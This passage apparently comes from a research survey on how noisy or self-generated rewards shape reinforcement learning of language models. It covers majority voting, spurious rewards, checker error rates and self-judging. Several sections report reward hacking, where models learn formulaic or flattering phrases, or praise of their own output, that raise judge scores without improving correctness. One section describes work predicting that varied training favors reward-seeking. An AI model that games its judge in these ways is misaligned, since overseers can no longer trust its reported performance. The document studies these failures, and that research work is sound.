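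Other evidence suggests that most of what reinforcement learning teaches lies in a shared direction. In experiments with eight models and seven algorithms, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that one dominant component of the parameter change recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning scores. But that component describes the total change over training and could include shared errors as well as shared skills.

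### How far errors turn the update

Wilson and colleagues split the voting update into a part along the answer-key update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-b)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp$$

The number *b* is the shrinkage. It makes the useful part of the step shorter, much like a lower learning rate. The other part, *E*⊥, changes the direction of the update. Its length divided by the length of the answer-key update is the misdirection, *R*:

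$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here ε is the share of problems with a wrong majority answer, *s*ₑ and ρₑ are the typical size and coherence of the errors, and *s*_g and ρ_g are the typical size and coherence of the answer-key gradients. Misdirection grows as errors become more common, larger or more alike, and shrinks as the answer-key gradients become more alike.

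Suppose that 30% of problems have a wrong pseudo-label, errors are as large as answer-key gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02. The table gives the misdirection for unrelated errors and for errors with a coherence of 0.04.

| Problems per update | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

When errors are unrelated, a large enough batch makes the misdirection as small as desired, whatever the error rate. Coherent errors keep it from falling below ε(*s*ₑ/*s*_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g), which is 0.42 here, however large the batch.

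### The same error rate with different results

To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues used the answer key to grade rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training, then reversed some of the rewards. They chose which rewards to reverse either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right solutions wrong and the shortest wrong solutions right. They then compared the direction of each update with that of the update from the unaltered rewards.

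Even two answer-key updates point in somewhat different directions when they come from different sets of problems. The cosine between them ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 in the models tested. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this sampling noise, so a corrected value of 1 means the two rewards would push the model in the same direction in a very large batch. Corrected values can be slightly above 1 because the correction is an estimate.

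| Rewards reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals shorten the average update without changing its direction. If each reward has a probability ε of reversal, the average update is 1 − 2ε times its original length, so 20% reversals leave 60% of it. When the length rule reverses 20% of rewards, it severely distorts the update, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the correct direction.

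The errors from majority voting behaved like random errors. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the rollouts, and its corrected cosine was 0.997. Rewards that favor one kind of response on every problem had lower corrected cosines, with 0.982 for a learned reward model, 0.975 for a vote for the answer with the most self-certainty, and −0.415 for a reward for length.

The damage depends on more than how coherent the errors are. The learned reward model's errors were somewhat more coherent than those from the 20% length rule, yet they barely changed the update's direction, which the formula allows if the errors are small. These comparisons cover only single updates before any training, so they do not show how either kind of error would affect a model over hundreds of steps.

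### Why the answer key still wins

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once by voting and once with the answer key. At step 20, the voting update was only 14 degrees from the answer-key update for the same batch and delivered 98% of that update's useful part. The two trained models still differed on MATH-500.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Gain from voting | Gain from the answer key |
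|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 attempts | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Training with voting achieved 90% of the answer key's gain in single-attempt accuracy but only about a quarter of its gain in majority accuracy, which ended at 77.2% with voting and 84.5% with the answer key. Much of what the model learned from voting was therefore to give its usual answer more often, as the sharpening account predicts.

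The remaining gap has no full explanation. Larger batches should help if sampling noise is the cause, but doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap. Voting errors from different steps were slightly correlated, which may explain part of it. Over nine steps, the average cosine between them was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the answer-key gradients. The voting errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than they would in a random walk.

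The main comparison also left out problems on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong, because the answer key gives no signal on them. When every rollout is wrong, a vote can still reward the most common wrong answer. Including these problems raised the misdirection in a batch from 0.43 to 0.75, although the corrected cosine stayed close to 1. A difficult training set contains more such problems, which may be one reason voting did worse on the DAPO problems.

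The age of the labels mattered more than their accuracy. Wilson and colleagues relabeled a batch from step 20 with the original model's majority answers, which were right on 33% of the problems, while the current model's were right on 35%. The old labels produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, while the current model's labels produced 98%.

These runs lasted 26 steps and used one model. The entropy of the model trained by voting rose sharply after step 15, and the researchers did not analyze what followed. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy on the DAPO problems peak only after 400 to 600 steps, so errors that cancel early in training could still become coherent later, for example if the model began to answer 1 to every problem.

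### Small sets and repeated visits

The cancellation argument is consistent with the experiment in which a model trained on 32 problems became more and more committed to its wrong answers, because that experiment lacks the conditions that make errors cancel. With fewer problems in a batch, each one has more influence on its own output. Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own gradient accounted for 3% to 10% of the change on the Qwen3 models when the batch held eight problems, and for 30% on the Llama model.

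Errors add up faster when a model repeats them on the same problem. Unrelated errors of equal size on 600 different problems add up to about 24 times the size of one, while the same error made on 600 visits to one problem adds up to 600 times the size of one. In practice the total stops growing before that, because the advantages fall to zero once all the rollouts agree. Wilson and colleagues name repeated visits as a case where their argument should fail.

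The same update can therefore entrench an error on one problem and improve the answers to others. In the clearest example, the earlier experiment by He and colleagues, training on one wrongly answered problem at a time corrected the answers to two others. Cancellation between problems cannot explain this, because each batch contained only one problem.

He and colleagues suggest that training made the model generally more confident, which helps on any problem where it tends to be right when it is confident. Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest a possible mechanism. On problems where the majority was wrong, the voting gradients still had a coherence of 0.009, slightly higher than the 0.007 of the answer-key gradients on the same problems. Rewarding a wrong answer can therefore strengthen something that many problems share, such as the habit of finishing a calculation, and whether doing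 so helps depends on what they share.

Models are also prone to memorizing small training sets when the labels are correct. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with an answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B nearly reached its highest reward after 302 training steps, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. A model judge found that the Llama model's correct answers were much less likely than the Qwen model's to follow from its written reasoning. Rahman and colleagues concluded that the Llama model had memorized many of the answers.

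### Training with random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including some that carry no useful information, and measured its gain on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 points |
| Chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Expected format | 13.8 points |

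Cancellation can explain why random errors leave a useful signal intact, but it cannot explain the effect of a purely random reward, which contains no signal. Shao and colleagues attribute that effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024 going up and 0.016 going down. A token with a probability of 0.9 reaches it at 0.72 going down but never going up, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to make already likely tokens more likely.

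One useful habit this strengthened in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code as part of its reasoning, which the model often does even though it cannot run the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of rationales with code from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concluded that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. When the algorithm strengthens the same habit on every problem, the effects add up even if the rewards are inconsistent.

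Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest instead that the model had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

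They also found that the untrained model's score had been too low. Its usual chat format, which wraps each question in special markers, made it perform worse, and part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. Random rewards and rewards for a common wrong answer still raised the Qwen model's score, but they had little effect on a Llama model's score or lowered it.

To remove the effect of memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations. On these problems, training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, given only for wrong answers, quickly damaged the model's reasoning.

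This is good evidence that useless rewards do not teach new mathematics. It does not show that every gain on MATH-500 came from memory, because long arithmetic also requires different habits from competition problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But for its tests, the paper treats a question as leaked if the model's answer changed from wrong to right during training, which partly assumes the conclusion. Whether the gains came from memory or habits, training drew on something the model already had.

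### The error rate at which learning reverses

A noisy checker can make two kinds of mistake. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that it rewards a wrong rollout and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. On average, a right rollout then earns 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that GRPO removes the constant part of the reward when it subtracts the group's mean, so the checker's errors scale the learning signal by *J*, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.7. If it accepted 40% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, *J* would be −0.1, and wrong answers would earn more on average than right ones.

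In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the sign of this value, *J*, determines the outcome. If *J* is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and noise mainly changes how long that takes. If it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The arithmetic experiments by Wu and colleagues fit this pattern, since correct rewards have a *J* of 1, random rewards 0 and inverted rewards −1.

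The same formula applies to reasoning if the reward is meant for valid steps. A flawed positive then counts as a rewarded error. In the notation of Wen and colleagues, *J* becomes *α* − *β*, the success rate of valid reasoning minus that of invalid reasoning. Their Logic Prior is therefore the condition that *J* is positive. In the group of eight rollouts on the triangle problem, *J* was 0.6.

Weak program tests also usually fall on the safe side of this boundary. Zhang notes that these tests accept too many programs but still separate right ones from wrong ones on average, so theory predicts that errors will not grow and will eventually disappear. In Zhang's experiment, the share of errors did not grow, but it declined in only one of the three model families.

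The boundary at zero assumes that a checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers whose mistakes follow a pattern. One accepted any number within a certain distance of the right answer. Another accepted only the half of that range above the right answer, or only the half below. The one-sided checker accepted a narrower range of errors but did more harm, especially to the model OLMo, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. With both checkers, the rate at which wrong answers earned rewards rose close to 100%, so the starting rate did little to predict the result.

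The same paper tested checkers that wrongly rewarded particular words. The effect depended mainly on how often the model already used the words and how strongly their use correlated with correct answers. An error in the checker may never matter if the model rarely triggers it, but a wrongly rewarded phrase that is already common can spread quickly.

Wrong labels can also match the model's own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models did worse once half of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on problems about graphs (networks of points and connections).

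An answer key that is wrong on 70% of problems can still favor right answers, because wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose the most common wrong answer makes up a share *w* of the wrong rollouts on each problem. If all problems are otherwise alike, the corrupted key rewards 30% of right rollouts and 0.7*w* of wrong ones, so *J* is positive as long as *w* is below about 43%. With half the labels corrupted, *J* stays positive unless all the wrong rollouts on each problem give the same answer, so this calculation cannot explain why Llama did badly. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, which suggests that it learned wrong answers as easily as right ones.

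### Learning from corrupted rationales

All the corruption described so far affected the reward. Fine-tuning experiments can corrupt the rationale directly, because the model learns to reproduce whatever text the researchers provide. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long rationales in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). Training on rationales that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more.

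The researchers concluded that the structure of a rationale matters more than the content of each step. This fits the argument about coherence, since false statements differ from problem to problem, while the habit of trying an approach, checking it and turning back appears in every problem. But the experiment did not measure gradients, and a rationale with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of valid steps. The rationales also came from stronger models, so a weak model's own mistakes might do more harm.

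In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The rationales were records of a standard search algorithm's steps, so a program could check each one. Even models trained on correct records often wrote invalid steps before a correct path. The researchers then trained models on mazes paired with correct paths but unrelated records. These models did about as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

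These results are reassuring about accuracy, but if a model can learn the right answers alongside irrelevant steps, good scores are no evidence that its steps are valid. In the maze experiment, the model also learned to write irrelevant steps because it was trained on them. Lu and colleagues found small accuracy losses after adding flawed positives to the training data, but this result doesn't show whether the model's steps were valid either.

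### Errors that many problems share

A misread number usually affects one problem, while a misconception can affect a whole subject. A majority vote will reward the misconception wherever most rollouts share it. Wilson and colleagues expect answer keys to have the greatest advantage over voting in subjects affected this way, although their experiments covered only mathematics.

The effect of a misconception also depends on the mix of problems. Suppose a fraction *q* of the errors in a batch come from the same false belief and have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, while the rest are unrelated. In a large batch, the coherence of all the errors is about 0.5*q*². If the belief causes 10% of the errors, the coherence is 0.005, a quarter of the value for correct signals in the earlier example. If it causes all of them, the coherence is 0.5. The belief that the two shorter sides of a triangle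 add up to the third might do little damage when training covers mathematics broadly, but a great deal when it focuses on right triangles.

A biased judge, such as one that prefers confident or long answers, can make the same kind of mistake across unrelated subjects. The length rule shows how destructive this can be, but the learned reward model shows that a real preference may change the direction of a single update only slightly. Even a small change could matter if it is in the same direction at every step.

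Some shortcuts work on more problems than others. Using the area formula for a perimeter works on a few triangles, so varied problems expose it. Working out what the grader will accept can earn reward in mathematics, programming and writing. If 1,000 training updates are divided equally among 10 tasks, 100 updates reinforce a trick that works on one task, while all 1,000 reinforce a strategy that works on every task. With 100 tasks, only 10 updates reinforce the trick, but all 1,000 still reinforce the general strategy.

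*Physics of RL* develops a toy mathematical model of this effect. It compares reasoning that deliberately seeks reward with behaviors that earn reward without any thought about it. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more varied training must be.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of argument into measurable quantities. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This complicates Wilson and colleagues' advice to use fresh and diverse problems, because variety helps cancel mistakes specific to one problem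 but not a bad strategy that earns reward on all of them.

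## When the model judges its own reasoning

A model that grades its own rationales could reject one that uses the area formula to find a perimeter, even when the answer is right, but only if it doesn't grade its own mistakes as correct.

Developers use self-critique in three ways. In run-time revision, a model reviews its answer and may change it, but its parameters stay the same. In self-judged reinforcement learning, the model's grades for its own rollouts become the reward, so any argument it wrongly approves becomes more common. In the third approach, developers train the judge alongside the solver, usually starting from judgments that people made or checked.

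### Mistakes the judge shares

Suppose a model writes 100 rationales, of which 60 are valid and 40 are flawed. A judge accepts 90% of the valid ones, or 54. If it also accepts 30% of the flawed ones, or 12, then 18% of the accepted rationales are flawed. If it shares the solver's mistakes and accepts 80% of the flawed ones, or 32, the flawed share rises to 37%. Accepting every rationale would make the share 40%, so the second judge hardly helps.

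In the notation of the previous section, *J* is 0.6 for the first judge and 0.1 for the second. Training with the second judge would still favor valid reasoning, but only one-sixth as strongly. This assumes the acceptance rates stay fixed, but training can change them by teaching the solver what the judge accepts. A shared mistake is also likely to recur on many problems, so its effects may add up instead of canceling.

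### Revising an answer without help

The best-known early evidence on self-critique was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. They compared this with earlier experiments that used the answer key to stop revising as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds without the key | Up to two rounds with the key |
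|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When an answer key determines which answers the model revises, correct answers are never changed. Even random guessing can then look like self-correction on five-choice questions. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random from the choices it had not yet tried, two extra guesses would have fixed half its errors and raised its CommonsenseQA score to 87.9%. Without the key, the model has to decide which answers to keep. In that setting, GPT-3.5 changed more GSM8K answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

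These models are now old, and later ones have had more training in revising. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in models' rationales and found that the models often corrected them as they continued writing. Even models without special training on long rationales did this.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model's ability to correct an error depends on who appears to have made it. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in the model's correction rate when the mistake is in its own response. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own response has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning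 training was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to fix many of the mistakes they had left uncorrected. Tsui traced this failure to training data. In several ordinary fine-tuning collections, the median example contained no correction markers such as "wait" or "however", while the medians in two collections written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

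Planted errors are easier to study than the natural errors that training rewards. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case a reminder to check would not help.

Reasoning models can also find the right answer and then discard it. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) examined the reasoning of four models on Japanese riddles. Depending on the model, 5% to 39% of wrong responses contained the right answer in the rationale before the final line. Some of these answers may have been passing guesses, but the model still failed to identify the best candidate it had written down.

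### Scores that rise without improvement

Repeated revision gives a model's misjudgments more chances to affect the result. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured self-bias, the average difference between the score a model gives its own work and the score the work deserves. They had models translate sentences and then revise the translations ten times, keeping a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Scores ran from −25 for a very bad translation to 0 for a perfect one.

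A human rater scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations before and after the models revised them. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, with no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 translated a passage about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. After two revisions that mostly changed the wording, GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect score, while the human rater still gave it −11. Self-bias also rose when models revised solutions to math problems.

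Part of this growth would occur with any noisy judge. The version with the highest score tends to be one that the judge overrates, and adding more versions makes this more likely. Xu and colleagues saw this when they had LLaMA2-7B pick the best of several translations. Its self-bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Training on the selected versions would reinforce whatever the model overrates.

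A preference for familiar style may add to the problem. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations from another system but overrated their own paraphrases of them, even though the paraphrases were worse. Xu and colleagues found less self-bias in a larger LLaMA2 model. Feedback from a grader with access to a reference translation reduced the bias further and led to real improvements.

### The generation–verification gap

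Self-judgment is useful when a model is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity, the generation–verification gap. For a solver *f* and a judge *g*, it is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = A\big(f[w_g]\big) - A(f)$$

Here *A* is average accuracy, and *f*[*w*_g] is the solver's distribution of answers, reweighted by the judge's scores. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the earlier example, if valid rationales count as correct, the first judge raises accuracy from 60% to 82%, a gap of 22 points. The judge that shares the solver's mistakes raises it only to 63%.

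A gap is most likely when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. To solve a sudoku, a model may have to search through many possibilities, but to check a finished grid it only has to look for repeated numbers. To check a factual answer, though, it usually has to know the fact already. Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one percentage point on factual questions for every Qwen-2 model they tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

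A model needs some skill to do even an easy check. On 4-by-4 sudokus, the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically no accuracy when their answers were filtered by their own judgments. The largest solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but the same filtering raised its accuracy by 17 points.

The gap also shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on solutions the models had approved. It shrank at a similar rate for models of all sizes. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find the right answer even once in many attempts. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognize rare right answers and settled on wrong ones, much as models trained by majority vote do.

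### Errors in a model's own work and in others'

A low gap could mean that a model judges poorly in general or that its own errors are especially hard for it to detect. To separate these explanations, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares how models judge their own solutions, those of related models, and those of other model families. The study covered 37 models and nine tests, and each judge reasoned in writing before giving its verdict.

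Filtering helped least when a model judged its own work and most when it judged the work of a model from another family. Models that solved problems better were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to approve those from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

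Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training. The trained versions solved more problems and judged the work of other model families more usefully, but they also approved more of their own wrong answers.

This may happen because the models already check their work while solving, rather than because reinforcement learning taught them to favor their own solutions. Qwen3 models included phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Errors in Qwen3's finished solutions have therefore often survived one check by the same model, and a second check is likely to miss many of them too. Whatever the cause, the judge approves errors that the solver is prone to make, so the effect on training is the same.

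*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar effect in questions about medical images. It compared only wrong answers and adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each solver's errors were. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% of its own at the low end of this range and 90% at the high end.

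Using a different model as the judge does not entirely remove the difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that errors from capable solvers are harder to detect, even when the judge is a reasoning model.

### Self-judgment as a reward

The simplest form of self-judged reinforcement learning prompts the model to judge whether its solution is correct and rewards the solution according to the probability of the answer "Yes". Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, training Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from an answer key.

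When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The rationales became formulaic, repeated the final answer, and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the solver learned patterns that most of the judges approved.

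*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a case in which training a model on its own judgments failed without any initial improvement. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The model then judged its own answers and was trained to favor those it accepted over those it rejected. After two rounds, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still 20%.

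Zhou also gave the answers to judges that were not involved in the training. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted, and *J*, the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | *J*, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the solver itself | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
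| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Unanimous panel of three families | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

The solver's errors had become more convincing to models in general. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average, so the errors were not simply longer or more boastful. *J* was still positive, but too small to improve accuracy.

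The two experiments differ in how much the solver could improve by reasoning. Rentschler and Roberts let the model write full solutions, so it could earn approval by solving problems properly, at least at first. Zhou's format largely prevented this. When Zhou allowed full reasoning on a related set of problems, the model started at 84% accuracy, and after training its approval rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 points. The gap could not be large, because the approval rate cannot exceed 100%, which leaves an accurate model little room for inflated approval. But this limit does not protect against flawed positives, because every right answer counts as a success.

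Superficial changes in wording can also sway a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's ratings of the model's reasoning. The system made the model wrap every rationale in stock phrases containing terms the judge favored. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the phrases added nothing to the reasoning.

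### A self-judge that did not collapse

He and colleagues got a better result on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, the numbers 4, 6 and 25 can reach 49 as 4 × 6 + 25. Four numbers can form up to 7,680 expressions, counting equivalent ones separately, but checking any one takes only a few calculations.

Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. Each model solved a puzzle and then judged whether its own solution was correct, and the verdict was its reward. Both models reached higher accuracy on new puzzles than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the solver appeared to exploit the judge. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered, while the share of solutions that were actually correct kept rising.

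The rise in correct solutions is better evidence than the recovery in the verdicts' accuracy that the reward was teaching the model to solve puzzles. The verdicts' accuracy stabilized above 50%, but a judge that approved everything would also become more accurate as the solver improved. The rise in correct solutions fits the idea of a generation–verification gap, because a judge that does the arithmetic can tell that 4 × 6 + 25 is not 50, however convincing the solution sounds.

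The judge also had to follow instructions reliably. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with one of two prompts for checking its work but not with the other. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just above 60% to over 80%. The experiment tested only small models on one kind of puzzle, so it does not show that self-judgment would be as stable for arguments that are harder to check.

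### Training the judge as well

Written proofs are much harder to check than Countdown solutions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* begins by observing that models trained on final answers often approve invalid proofs. When the researchers asked their proof-writing model to assess its proofs as it wrote them, it tended to claim they were correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore trained the verifier first. They collected 17,503 problems that require proofs, generated proofs for them, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete proof received 1, one with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier wrote a list of faults and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ was its score and *s* was the mathematician's, provided it followed the required format.

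With this reward, the verifier could invent a fault, correctly score a bad proof as 0, and earn full reward, making its critique a flawed positive. To prevent this, the researchers used mathematicians' grades of critiques to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults are real and justify the score. Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the reward raised the average quality of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of the scores. These quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are not fully independent evidence of improvement. Pan and colleagues describe a related meta-judge that evaluates a model's judgments and corrects for a preference for long answers.

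The proof writer then learned to produce both a proof and an honest assessment of it. Its reward, again provided that the format was right, was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the writer's own score, and *m* is the quality of its self-assessment. A writer that admits that a worthless proof is worthless can earn 0.24, while one that claims it is perfect earns nothing. A good proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. But a flawed proof that deceives the verifier can also earn 1 if the writer praises it, so honesty pays only as far as the verifier can detect mistakes.

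As the writer improved, the verifier needed harder examples. To label each new proof, the researchers ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks.

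Repeated checking helps only with faults that the verifier can sometimes detect, because a fault it always misses will pass any number of checks. For the hardest problems, the final system kept revising until a proof passed 64 checks or the system reached a limit. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a fault, the fault survives all 64 only about 0.1% of the time.

Mathematicians graded the final system's contest proofs, which provides independent evidence of its ability. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to judge its own reasoning, although the results do not show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

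Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that explicitly training small models to check solutions made them much better at judging both their own work and others'. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent trained to carry out multistep tasks also identified its own problematic steps. Its accuracy at this, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps. The agent's judgments had only a small weight in the reward, which also included a reliable signal of whether the task had succeeded. F1, a balanced measure of performance, rose less, from 77.1% to 84.9%, so some of the increase in accuracy may have come from a change in how often problematic steps occurred.

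### What makes a self-judge informative

Giving a self-judge information that the solver did not use can improve its judgments. Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the solver's. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers under this procedure, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer. Using the commit-first verdicts as the reward also prevented the inflated approval seen in the earlier runs.

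The judge in this experiment had a large advantage, because it could solve about 93% of the problems that the solver got wrong. Without such an advantage, a judge that commits to its own answer first is only checking whether two rollouts agree. In the earlier triangle example, 40% of rollouts answered 34 and 35% correctly answered 30. A judge whose answers followed the same distribution would accept the wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. *J* would be −0.05, and training would favor the error, as it does with a majority vote.

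The result of a mechanical check does not depend on the model's beliefs. A program can evaluate a Countdown expression or run code, and a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. Such a check can help even if it determines only part of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how digital environments respond to actions, reports that a model can learn to insert praise for its own output to raise a judge's score. Part of the reward there comes from fixed rules, so praise earns nothing where the correct output is known exactly.

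True labels can also help keep the judge reliable, and a few may be enough. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but showed the judge the correct answer on a small share of problems. Accuracy stayed stable with 10% and declined only slightly with 1%. The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few labels worked. Raising the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1 to the reward, while a judge that has been shown the correct answer and lowers the probability to 0.001 subtracts almost 7.

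These labels covered only final answers, so a judge trained on them could still approve a solution that used the area formula and happened to get the correct perimeter of 30. The mathematicians who trained DeepSeek's verifier graded whole proofs and checked whether the faults the verifier reported were real. Such labels cost far more, but the judge learns from them to distinguish a valid argument from an invalid one that reaches the same result.

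## Whether the stated reasons produce the answer

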